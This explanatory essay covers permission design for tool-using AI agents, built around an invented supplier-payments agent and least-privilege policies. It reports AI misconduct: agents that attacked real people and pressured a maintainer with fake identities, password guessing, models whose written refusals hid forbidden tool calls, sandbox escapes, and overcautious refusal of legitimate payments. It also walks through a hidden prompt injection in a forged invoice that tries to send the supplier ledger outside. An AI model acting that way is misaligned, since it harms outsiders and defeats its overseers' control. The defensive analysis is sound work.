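# Designing AI agent permissions on the assumption that refusals will fail

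## Agents, permissions and refusals

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with ordinary software. The model receives a request and proposes actions, such as searching a database or sending an email. The software carries out the actions and returns the results, which the model uses to select its next action. An agent can move money or delete a file by mistake before anyone has checked, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually does harm only if somebody acts on it.

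Companies now give agents many tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of those tools take actions rather than only looking up information.

Two kinds of safeguard can help prevent an agent from taking harmful actions. The company that develops the model trains it to decline harmful or unauthorised requests. The organisation that runs the agent can also set permissions, which are rules that software enforces outside the model. Computer security has long used such rules, including the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the permissions that the current task needs. How strict the permissions should be depends a good deal on how far the organisation trusts the model's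 training, and the cautious assumption is that the training will sometimes fail.

### An invented payments agent

One example makes the choices easier to compare. The company in it does not exist and all its figures are fictional.

The company has put an agent in charge of paying its suppliers. In a normal week the agent pays about 40 invoices averaging €2,500, a total of €100,000, from an account that holds €900,000, enough for nine weeks. The agent has six tools. `read_inbox` fetches incoming mail, `read_file` opens documents on the company's shared drive, and `lookup_supplier` retrieves the details the company holds for a supplier. `pay` makes a bank transfer, `send_email` sends a message from the company's address, and `delete_record` removes an entry from the accounts.

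This week one of the 40 invoices comes from a fraudster posing as a regular supplier. It is for €2,500 and looks much like the supplier's earlier invoices, but it gives new bank details. It also contains an instruction, invisible to a human reader, to email the supplier ledger to an outside address. The ledger is a file on the shared drive with every supplier's contacts, bank details and payment history.

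### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on that company's Claude models, has the central fact in one sentence: "The model never runs anything on its own." What the model produces is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For the payments agent, the loop goes like this:

1. A clerk in the accounts department types a request to pay the invoices that came in this week. The software sends the model this request, along with a description of each tool and the arguments it takes.
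2. The model replies with a tool call, for instance `read_inbox` with this week's dates. Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
3. The software picks the call out of the reply and executes it, here by logging in to the mail server with the company's credentials and fetching the messages.
4. The software adds the messages to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
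5. The model makes another call, which takes the loop back to step 2, or it writes a final answer and the loop ends.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for the GPT models, describes the same cycle and warns programmers that one reply may contain several calls. If the payments agent reads the inbox once, looks up the supplier on each invoice and pays each invoice separately, the clerk's one-line request leads to 81 tool calls, and the clerk may see only the final answer.

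In one variant, the model's developer runs the tool on its own servers, as Anthropic does for web search, among other tools. The customer's software usually receives notice of such a call only after it has run, so it cannot inspect the call beforehand. All six of the payments agent's tools run on the company's side.

In step 3, text turns into a payment or a deletion. Surapani and colleagues build their whole review around this step because, they argue, questions of identity, intent and permission all have to be settled there. Step 4 matters because it lets strangers' words into the conversation.

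### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. David C attributes the problem to how language models work. A database engine can keep instructions and data separate, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) observes that the surrounding software typically returns tool results to the model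 without explicitly marking how far to trust them.

Developers try to teach models to distinguish commands from information. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, in the order system, developer, user and tools. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to treat instructions inside an email or a document as information, not commands. These are learned habits, however, and in David C's view they add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

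The hidden instruction in the forged invoice is an attempt at prompt injection, but the new bank details are just false data. The agent needs an amount and an account number to do its job, and an invoice is the natural place to find them. So a model that ignored all commands in invoices could still pay the fraudster.

### Refusals and permission checks

A refusal is the model's decision, learned in training, not to take an action or give an answer. It happens at step 2 of the loop, when the model replies without making the call, so the software has nothing to execute. A permission check happens at step 3, after the model has made the call. The software compares the call with a rule, then either executes it or sends back an error. The check works the same way whether a fraudster tricked the model, the model misread the request, or the call was sensible.

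The word "refusal" causes some confusion because programmers also use it for cases where the model didn't decide to decline. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the company runs separate classifiers (programs that screen the model's output), and that the software receives the code "refusal" when a classifier cuts a reply short. When the model itself decides to decline, the software receives ordinary text with no special code.

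A model's ordinary text is also weak evidence that it took no action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) describe a model that wrote that it must follow data protection protocols but, in the same interaction, called tools with forbidden arguments to query clinical data and export a document. They found such cases in all six leading models they tested. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) concludes that a written refusal cannot prove that the model withheld the tool call. A refusal in chat also doesn't predict very well what a model will do once it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that five open models made unsafe calls on 10 to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat.

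*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a short proof of a more basic difference between the two safeguards, adapted here to the payments agent. In each of two weeks, the model receives exactly the same text, an invoice with new bank details. The real supplier wrote it in the first week and a fraudster wrote it in the second, but the text does not show this. Any fixed rule based only on the text and the clerk's request must therefore treat the two weeks alike, so the agent will either pay the fraudster or turn away the supplier.

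The software could tell the model who the author was, and that would probably help. But the company would then be relying on the model to use that information properly, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt assume a model that may behave as badly as possible. They also prove a companion result about the limits of rules. If the rules allow the agent to pay either of two invoices, nobody can tell from the rules which one the clerk wanted, so the agent's model has to interpret the request.

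### Principals, and what they may do

A permission is a rule, enforced outside the model, that lets a given party take a given action on a given resource. The party is usually called a principal, a term with at least two meanings in writing about agents. Anthropic uses it for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf Claude acts: Anthropic itself, the business that deploys the model, and the user. Someone who merely sends an email is not a principal in this sense. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt use the term for any user or agent that can author information, and they attribute a document's contents to its author.

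The wider sense of "principal" is more useful for setting permissions. It covers any person, organisation or agent on whose authority an action is taken or whose information influences it. The payments agent's principals therefore include the company, the clerk, the real suppliers and the fraudster. The fraudster counts as a principal by influencing what the agent does, even though the rules give the fraudster no permission. Influence and permission are most easily confused in the inbox because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, it is both something the agent may read and a channel for hostile instructions.

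Permission also differs from intention and from ability, which is what the model can do with the tools it has. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) mentions a draft protocol that separates having a tool from being allowed to take a particular action with specific argument values. For example, an agent may have the `pay` tool without being allowed to send €2,500 to a given account today.

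Intention is what the user wanted, and it is harder to determine. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the request as the user stated it, the software's interpretation of it, and the part of that interpretation that the rules permit. Some of the user's meaning can be lost at each step. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to "clear" last month's invoices. In an accounts department that probably means paying them, but it could mean deleting them, and the agent has tools for both. *Intent Contracts* (2026) describes the same problem with requests to restart a service or remove a batch of jobs. The agent picks one reading of an ambiguous request and, without intending harm, does more than the user authorised.

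An agent's reachable harm is the worst outcome its permissions allow if the model makes every choice badly. David C expresses much the same idea when he writes that injection raises the possible damage to whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The measure deliberately excludes probability, so better training may make a disaster less likely but doesn't change the reachable harm.

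### One run with no limits except the model's judgement

Now suppose the company sets no rules. The agent's credentials work for all six tools with any arguments, so it is permitted to do anything it is able to do.

After the clerk submits the request, the model calls `read_inbox` and receives the 40 invoices, including the forgery. When it reaches the forgery, it calls `lookup_supplier`, which returns the supplier's old account number, different from the one on the invoice. Suppliers do change banks, and the agent has no instructions for that case, so the model has to guess which number is right. If it chooses the newer one, it calls `pay` with €2,500 and the fraudster's account, and the software makes the transfer.

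The hidden instruction is still in the conversation, and the model treats it as part of the job. It calls `read_file` to open the ledger and `send_email` to send the contents to the outside address, and the software executes both calls. The model then finishes the list and sends the clerk an accurate report that it has paid 40 invoices.

A good model may well notice the hidden text and refuse to act on it, and it may also question the bank details. But only the model's judgement prevents the harm, because the software would execute the calls if the model made them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe a similar risk in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their example is an agent that gathers a month's invoices and emails them to an accounting department. In a naive version, a single file could make the agent read other files and send them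 to an attacker.

The stolen ledger is a bigger loss than the €2,500, because the leak can't be undone and the fraudster can use the ledger to forge invoices from the company's other suppliers. No single call in the theft would have looked strange, since the agent presumably reads files and sends emails routinely. According to Chu, one thing that distinguishes attacks on agents is that harm can come from combining actions that are each authorised.

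The run above was also a mild one. The fraudster asked for one ordinary payment and one file, and the tools allow much more:

| Tool | Ordinary use | Worst use with no limits |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Find the week's invoices | Expose confidential mail, and let any outsider put text in front of the model |
| `read_file` | Open a contract or an order | Open any file on the shared drive |
| `lookup_supplier` | Compare an invoice with the company's own details | Collect every supplier's details |
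| `pay` | Make about 40 transfers averaging €2,500 | Send the whole €900,000 to a stranger |
| `send_email` | Answer a supplier's question | Send company files to anyone, or send suppliers false instructions from the company's real address |
| `delete_record` | Remove a duplicate entry | Wipe the accounts, including the entries that would show the fraud |

The agent's permissions allow up to €900,000 in financial losses, equal to 360 average invoices. They also allow file leaks and record deletions, whose cost is harder to estimate.

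Some of the damage can happen without a fraudster. A supplier sends a reminder about an invoice that the agent has already paid, the model mistakes it for a new invoice, and the company pays twice. Or the agent misunderstands the clerk's request to clear last month's invoices and deletes them.

The model can also be too cautious. When a small supplier changes banks, the payments agent might wrongly suspect fraud and refuse to pay, leaving the supplier waiting for its money. Anthropic treats this kind of failure as a real harm and does not accept that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. In this case the supplier would probably ring the accounts department to complain, so the mistake would be noticed.

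## The case for assuming that refusals will fail

With no rules in place, the payments agent is safe only while its model declines every harmful call. The argument against relying on that has three premises:

1. Refusals are statistical. Training makes a harmful call less likely without ruling it out.
2. Small chances accumulate, because attackers can try again and agents act many times.
3. Some harm is permanent.

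If all three premises are true, an organisation that relies on refusals alone should expect permanent harm sooner or later. The argument holds even if refusals rarely fail, and someone who accepts it can still think that training prevents most of the harm. It also depends on an unstated fourth premise, that the organisation has some other safeguard whose drawbacks are smaller than the harm it prevents. If a clerk had to approve each of the payments agent's 81 calls, for example, the company would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

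The first premise follows from how language models work. In the formal model that Buckley and Schroeder de Witt use, a language model assigns probabilities to possible replies and actions based on the text so far. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request may lead to a refusal one time and a tool call the next.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, reports that the model refused 89% of the time when it was set up as a coding agent and given requests that break Anthropic's usage policy, such as requests to write malware. The test used 61 requests, each given ten times. It left out some safeguards that a finished product may have, so the figure describes the model's own judgement.

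Training a model to refuse more can also make it less useful. On a matching set of 61 sensitive but permitted requests, Opus 5 helped 99.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, refused slightly more of the malicious requests (92%) but failed to help with about 8% of the permitted ones.

### Three kinds of failure

A model that should have declined an action may take it for quite different reasons.

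**The agent obeys an attacker.** The attacker may be the user, as in the malware test, or a stranger who hides an instruction in text the agent reads, as in the forged invoice.

**It misjudges an honest task.** The payments agent mistakes a reminder for a new invoice and pays the same bill twice. Refusal training offers little protection because an honest task gives the model no reason to refuse. When Anthropic inspected more than a million of Opus 5's training transcripts, it found a surprising number in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. A payments agent with that habit might tell the clerk that a supplier's new account number is right when it has only guessed.

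**The agent exceeds its authority to reach its goal.** An early version of Opus 5 accidentally lost its login to a service and started guessing passwords. Anthropic also describes a case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to make him change his mind.

These categories overlap a little. The new bank details on the forged invoice come from an attacker but contain no instruction, so prompt injection tests measure only part of the danger from that invoice.

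### How often models obey injected instructions

Laboratories measure prompt injection better than the other failures. Much of the evidence comes from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with several model developers, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. Competition participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios where a successful injection would do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. The final benchmark contains 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models.

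Anthropic reports that attackers succeed 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures are 3.1% and 20.0%. Against Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from any other company, attackers with 15 attempts succeed 16.5% of the time. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but the set-up didn't obviously favour its models. It tested them without extra safeguards and tested the others through their public services, which may have had some.

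Nobody designed those 1,130 attacks for Opus 5, and a determined attacker would adapt. Anthropic therefore runs other tests in which the attackers can refine their attacks on the test scenarios and make many attempts at each. These are the results for Opus 5 when it reasons at length before acting:

| Setting | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, with safeguards |
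|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (200 attempts per scenario) | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer through its screen (200 attempts) | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web (10 attempts) | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the coding results, fewer than one attempt in 150 worked, but the attacker eventually got through in about a third of the scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on their target like this, and that repeated attempts make it more likely that somebody notices them.

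The zero for browsing is impressive, but it does not measure the model alone, because attacks also had to get past a separate classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations and 2.3% of real situations were vulnerable, the test would find no successful attacks one time in 20.

Robustness in one setting is a poor guide to robustness in another. Against Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with fewer restrictions on uses such as cybersecurity, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in coding but 29.7% succeeded in browsing. VentureBeat describes a similar gap in the older Claude Opus 4.6. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a screen. A company would have to test its own payments agent to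 learn how often attempts against it succeed.

It would also have to test the whole product, because the model that answers may not be the one the product names. Anthropic explains in its card for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, that the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer when a safety classifier blocks a request. Anthropic's injection tests of Fable 5.1 reflect this arrangement. The switch could matter, since 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in the coding test, more than twelve times the rate for Opus 5.

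### What happens when attackers try again

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The same formula applies to honest mistakes. If the payments agent mishandled one invoice in 1,000, the chance of at least one error would be 3.9% in a week of 40 invoices and 88% in a year of 2,080.

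The formula doesn't fit the results on Gray Swan's benchmark very well, however:

| Model | Measured, 1 attempt | Formula's prediction, 15 attempts | Measured, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

Attackers succeeded less often against all three models than the formula predicts. Rounding can't explain the gap for Opus 5. Even if its true one-attempt rate were 0.15%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would still give 2.2%.

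The most likely explanation is that the attempts aren't independent, because a model's weaknesses are concentrated in a few situations. For example, an agent might have 30 kinds of task. Injections never work in 29 of them, and each attempt has a 6% chance of working in the other. Averaged over all 30, a single attempt would succeed 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 2.0% of the time. These rates match the figures for Opus 5.

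Anthropic's screen-control test shows this kind of concentration. The attacker succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, those successes would probably have been spread over about nine of the 14 scenarios, but all of them occurred in one, where the attacker succeeded in about 7.5% of attempts.

When successful attacks are concentrated in a few tasks, the average success rate looks reassuring, but the risk to any one agent is hard to predict. In the invented example, even an attacker with unlimited attempts would succeed in only one of the 30 tasks. But a company whose agent did that task all day would face a 60% chance of a breach within 15 attempts, and it might not know that the task was vulnerable.

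Even so, attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. Very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The gap grows with the number of attempts, as one would expect if some scenarios were nearly immune, but an attacker with 100 attempts still succeeded more often than not.

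### An incident with no attacker

Injection tests don't cover agents that exceed their authority without encouragement, and the best evidence of that failure comes from an accident. AISI tests how well new models can hack by setting them challenges on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, between 25 and 28 July 2026, some agents in one of these tests took action against real people and organisations on the live internet.

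AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut down all the runs within about an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on human vigilance.

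The conditions were unusual. AISI had left internet access on, partly so the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

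AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It explains that such instructions hadn't clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training (training to act as their developers intend). The institute had sandboxed the agents to protect its own systems, and no agent tried to break out. But the test relied largely on the models' judgement to protect everyone else on the internet.

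Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later replayed the worst run in a simulation. They stopped the task just before the attack and edited the agent's summary of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they questioned Mythos 5 about the edited version, it usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

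Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the worst case. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, though Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected a test.

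The models' written reasoning suggests why a model that answers correctly in conversation may not refuse in the middle of a task. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model apparently didn't consider such harm. Mythos 5 also tended to find bad reasons to think that its target was simulated. It often took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants.

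Other laboratories' tests have gone wrong too. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two further cases on the same day as AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet.

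Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is good evidence that such behaviour is rare, at least in the settings those transcripts cover. But the four cases count against relying on outside controls alone, because the control failed first and a more careful model could still have prevented the harm.

AISI (2026) has since concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It now requires a positive reason for granting internet access in its tests and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run.

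### What better training cannot guarantee

Better training may reduce all of these rates, but it can't remove the limit in Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's first proposition, which the identical invoices illustrated. A deterministic safeguard that checks only the model's text and the user's request must treat the real invoice and the forged one alike, so it can't guarantee that it will never allow an unauthorised action.

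Taken literally, the proposition has an exception, which the paper mentions, because a safeguard that refuses everything never admits an unauthorised action. The proof shows that no safeguard of this kind can stop every unauthorised action and also let the authorised ones through. Adding randomness wouldn't help, because the safeguard would pay the fraudster with the same probability as the real supplier.

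The second proposition was that outside rules can't determine which of several permitted actions the user wanted. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt infer that a workable defence needs rules outside the model to decide which actions are allowed, and the model to choose among them. Their own rule allows an action only if everyone who influenced it has permission for it.

The propositions justify only a limited conclusion, because outside rules can separate the two invoices only if the software has a correct record of who wrote each one. A fraudster who broke into the supplier's real mailbox would appear in that record as the supplier, and the rules would let the payment through. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt state that their security theorem assumes accurate records.

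They are right to assume the worst about the model's behaviour when the goal is a guarantee. That assumption is also why they hold that a benchmark, which tests a model against a fixed set of attacks, can't provide one. But companies usually rely on much less than a guarantee. For example, no employer has proof that its clerks will never pay a forged invoice.

### When robustness is good enough

The best reply to this argument is that a model that obeys one injected instruction in 500 may well be more reliable than a tired clerk, and the figures are improving quickly. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of successful attempts in Anthropic's browsing test fell from 31.5% to 3.7%. Anthropic also finds that biased reasoning like that of Mythos 5 has declined over time across its production models. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026)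 reports that the company's November model was less prone to escaping from sandboxes in controlled tests.

Whether this is enough depends on the stakes. A rough estimate of the expected yearly loss is *n* × *p* × *L*, where *n* is the number of attacks an agent meets in a year, *p* is the probability that each one succeeds, and *L* is the loss from each success. If one invoice a week contains a hidden instruction to make an extra payment, *n* is 52, and we can borrow the 0.2% figure for *p*.

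If the instruction is to send €2,500, the expected loss is €260 a year. Checking 2,080 invoices by hand would cost far more, so the company would be right to rely on the model. If the instruction is to send the whole €900,000, the expected loss is €93,600 a year. The company would also have about a 10% chance each year of losing everything in the account, and it might not survive that loss.

The two cases also differ in how much an error in the estimate of *p* matters. Suppose that paying invoices is one of the model's weak spots and the true rate is 6%. The expected loss from the small payments rises to €7,800 a year, which is bearable, but the chance of losing the whole balance during the year rises to 96%. Since weaknesses seem to be concentrated in a few situations, a company should take the possibility of such an error seriously.

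So the objection holds when each loss is small, somebody will notice it, and the company can repair it. An agent that summarises documents for someone who could read them anyway, or drafts replies that a person checks and sends, probably meets these conditions if it can't act in any other way. The objection doesn't hold for leaking the supplier ledger, which the company can't recall once a stranger has it, or for deleting the accounts that would reveal a fraud.

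Small losses matter more to a company that supplies agents to thousands of customers. Anthropic notes that one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker having to choose a target. If the customers all use the same model, many of them may suffer the loss on the same day.

The calculation is also much harder for agents that exceed their authority, because nobody has a good estimate of *p*. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, which could still mean up to 100 in every million. In AISI's test, the rate for Mythos 5 was about one run in five. The two figures measure different things under very different conditions, and an ordinary company has no obvious way to tell where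 its own agent would fall between them.

Overall judgements are similarly uncertain. In July, Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Opus 5, meaning the risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions, as "very low". In November, it rated the risk of Mythos 5.2 as "low", and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The company in the example can't do much about *p*, which depends on the model's developer and on how hard attackers try. It has far more control over *L*, because it decides how much money the agent can send and which files the agent can open.

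## Least privilege and capability scoping

The payments agent needs to send about €100,000 a week to known suppliers, but its credentials let it send €900,000 to anyone. The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege, which limits a program's rights so that it can do less damage when it goes wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

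Many companies give agents more access than each task needs. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent typically receives a fixed set of credentials at set-up, enough for everything its role might involve, and holds all of them during every task. Noyan's case for narrowing this access doesn't depend on refusals, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't hold, however badly the model reasons.

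### Lists, tickets and ambient authority

There are two classic ways to record who may do what. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, an access control list belongs to a resource and names the principals who may use it. A capability belongs to a principal. It is an unforgeable ticket that names a resource and proves that the holder may use it. (AI researchers also use "capability" for a model's skills, which is a different thing.)

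If the access list for the company's shared drive includes the payments agent, the agent can open every file there in every run. A capability system could instead issue the agent tickets for the relevant contracts and orders at the start of each run. The agent couldn't open the supplier ledger because it would have no ticket for it.

Either a ticket or an access list can cover anything from a single file to the whole drive, though, depending on how carefully it is written. How long the rights last and what the agent can use them for matter more. A program has ambient authority when it can use all its rights at any time, for any purpose. The payments agent had ambient authority in the run without limits. The same login opened both the contracts and the ledger, and it worked for the fraudster's instruction as well as for the clerk's request.

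Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on a user's account without learning the password. The application receives a token with one or more scopes, each covering a type of operation, such as making transfers. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that dividing scopes more finely can't make them fit an agent's task. The clerk wants to pay the amount on a particular invoice to the account in the company's records. No scope can express this, because the correct amount and account depend on the task and on data that another service may hold. The bank therefore can't distinguish the intended transfer from any other transfer within the scope.

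### A policy for the payments agent

Surapani and colleagues define least privilege for agents at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments it may use and how much data comes back. For an agent that handles money, limits on amount, frequency and duration matter too:

| Question | Narrow answer for the payments agent |
|---|---|
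| Which tools? | Five of the six, without `delete_record` |
| Which arguments? | `pay` only to a registered supplier's account |
| Which resources? | Only the folders that hold contracts and orders |
| How much? | At most €120,000 a week |
| How often? | At most 60 supplier lookups a week |
| For how long? | Until the current run ends |

Companies can easily overlook how long an agent keeps a permission. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over time. A company might correctly check every transfer an agent makes on Monday, but still leave it able to make transfers on Thursday, when its only task is to summarise mail and it reads a hostile message.

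The full policy is short enough to write in a few lines:

```
By default, block every call.
All permissions end when the run ends.

read_inbox:       allow if the folder is "Invoices"
read_file:        allow if the file is in "Contracts" or "Orders"
lookup_supplier:  allow up to 60 lookups a week
pay:              allow if the account is registered to a supplier
                  and the week's payments, including this one,
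                  come to at most €120,000
send_email:       allow if every recipient works at the company
delete_record:    never allow
```

Suppose the model follows every instruction in the forged invoice. The software still blocks the resulting calls, without anyone having to recognise the fraud. It blocks the `pay` call because the fraudster's account isn't registered, the attempt to open the ledger because the file is in neither of the permitted folders, and the email because it is going to an outside address.

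The policy also reduces the harm the agent can do. The agent can no longer wipe the accounts or send files to strangers. It can still misdirect up to €120,000 a week, but only to registered suppliers, who would probably return most of it. In a normal week, legitimate invoices use €100,000 of the limit, leaving €20,000, the value of eight average invoices. If the agent used the whole limit every week and nobody checked, it would empty the account in seven and a half weeks.

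The policy still allows some harmful payments. A dishonest supplier on the register can send an inflated invoice. The agent can also mistake a reminder for a new invoice and pay twice, which the policy allows because both payments go to a registered account. The company could block a second payment for the same invoice number, but that would help only if the number came from a reliable record. If the model enters the number itself, it may get it wrong when it misreads the reminder. Similarly, the register of accounts protects the company only as long as the agent can't edit it.

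The policy also blocks or delays legitimate work. A supplier that changes banks has to wait until somebody updates the register. The agent can't answer suppliers' questions by email, and in a week with €130,000 of genuine invoices it would leave some of them unpaid. Surapani and colleagues therefore want to judge such systems by wrongly blocked calls, delays and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop.

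A task may have no single least set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases where two permissions would each suffice for a task and neither includes the other. For example, an agent could check an order by opening the orders folder or searching a purchasing database. Each option exposes some data that the other doesn't, so the company has to decide which exposure is more acceptable.

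### How a policy engine checks a call

Enforcing a policy requires software that checks each of the model's tool calls before it runs. Programmers can't assume that their agent framework provides this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common frameworks and found that they let developers choose which tools to expose but don't, by default, authorise each call.

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, adds the missing check. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions on the arguments. When the model makes a call, the engine does the following:

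1. It collects the rules for that tool and tests the "forbid" rules first. If one matches, it blocks the call.
2. It then tests the "allow" rules. If one matches, the call goes ahead unchanged.
3. If nothing matches, it blocks the call.
4. After blocking a call, it normally sends the model an error that gives the reason, so that the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

These steps use no language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. Progent can express most of the payments policy, but rules in its published language can refer only to fixed values and the arguments of the current call, so the weekly total would need a counter elsewhere, perhaps in the `pay` tool.

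Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which injected instructions try to divert agents from banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The share of attacks that made the agent do what the attacker wanted fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as without Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

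The main tests of Progent used GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted more attacks on its own, Progent cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Progent therefore seems to add protection even when the model is fairly robust, though much of the large drop in the main tests reflects how vulnerable GPT-4o was without it.

AgentDojo also gives some evidence for checking arguments. A simpler defence, which has a model choose the necessary tools in advance and removes the rest, stopped fewer attacks and reduced utility (the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes) more. The payments agent needs `pay` to do its job, but without further limits on `pay`, the fraudster can use it too.

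*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works with broader permissions, grouping tool calls by the OAuth scopes of real services such as Gmail and Slack. It arranges the groups in a hierarchy, treating those that cover more tools as more sensitive. The agent submits a plan, and a solver finds the smallest set of permissions that covers it. The user approves any new permissions, much as phone users do when an app first requests camera access. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and forwards only permitted calls.

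MiniScope added at most 7% to running time and found six real products that requested more permissions than they needed. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to pick the minimal permissions instead, proprietary models reached only 70 to 83% of the optimum and open models 20 to 34%. The user requests were synthetic because real ones are private.

However, a solver can minimise permissions only for the plan it receives. If a hidden instruction has added an outside email to the plan, the smallest sufficient set will include permission to send it, and the user has to spot the problem. Zhu and colleagues also state that MiniScope doesn't prevent misuse within a scope the user has granted. For the payments agent, the same permission would cover a transfer to the fraudster and a transfer to the real supplier.

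### Who writes the policy

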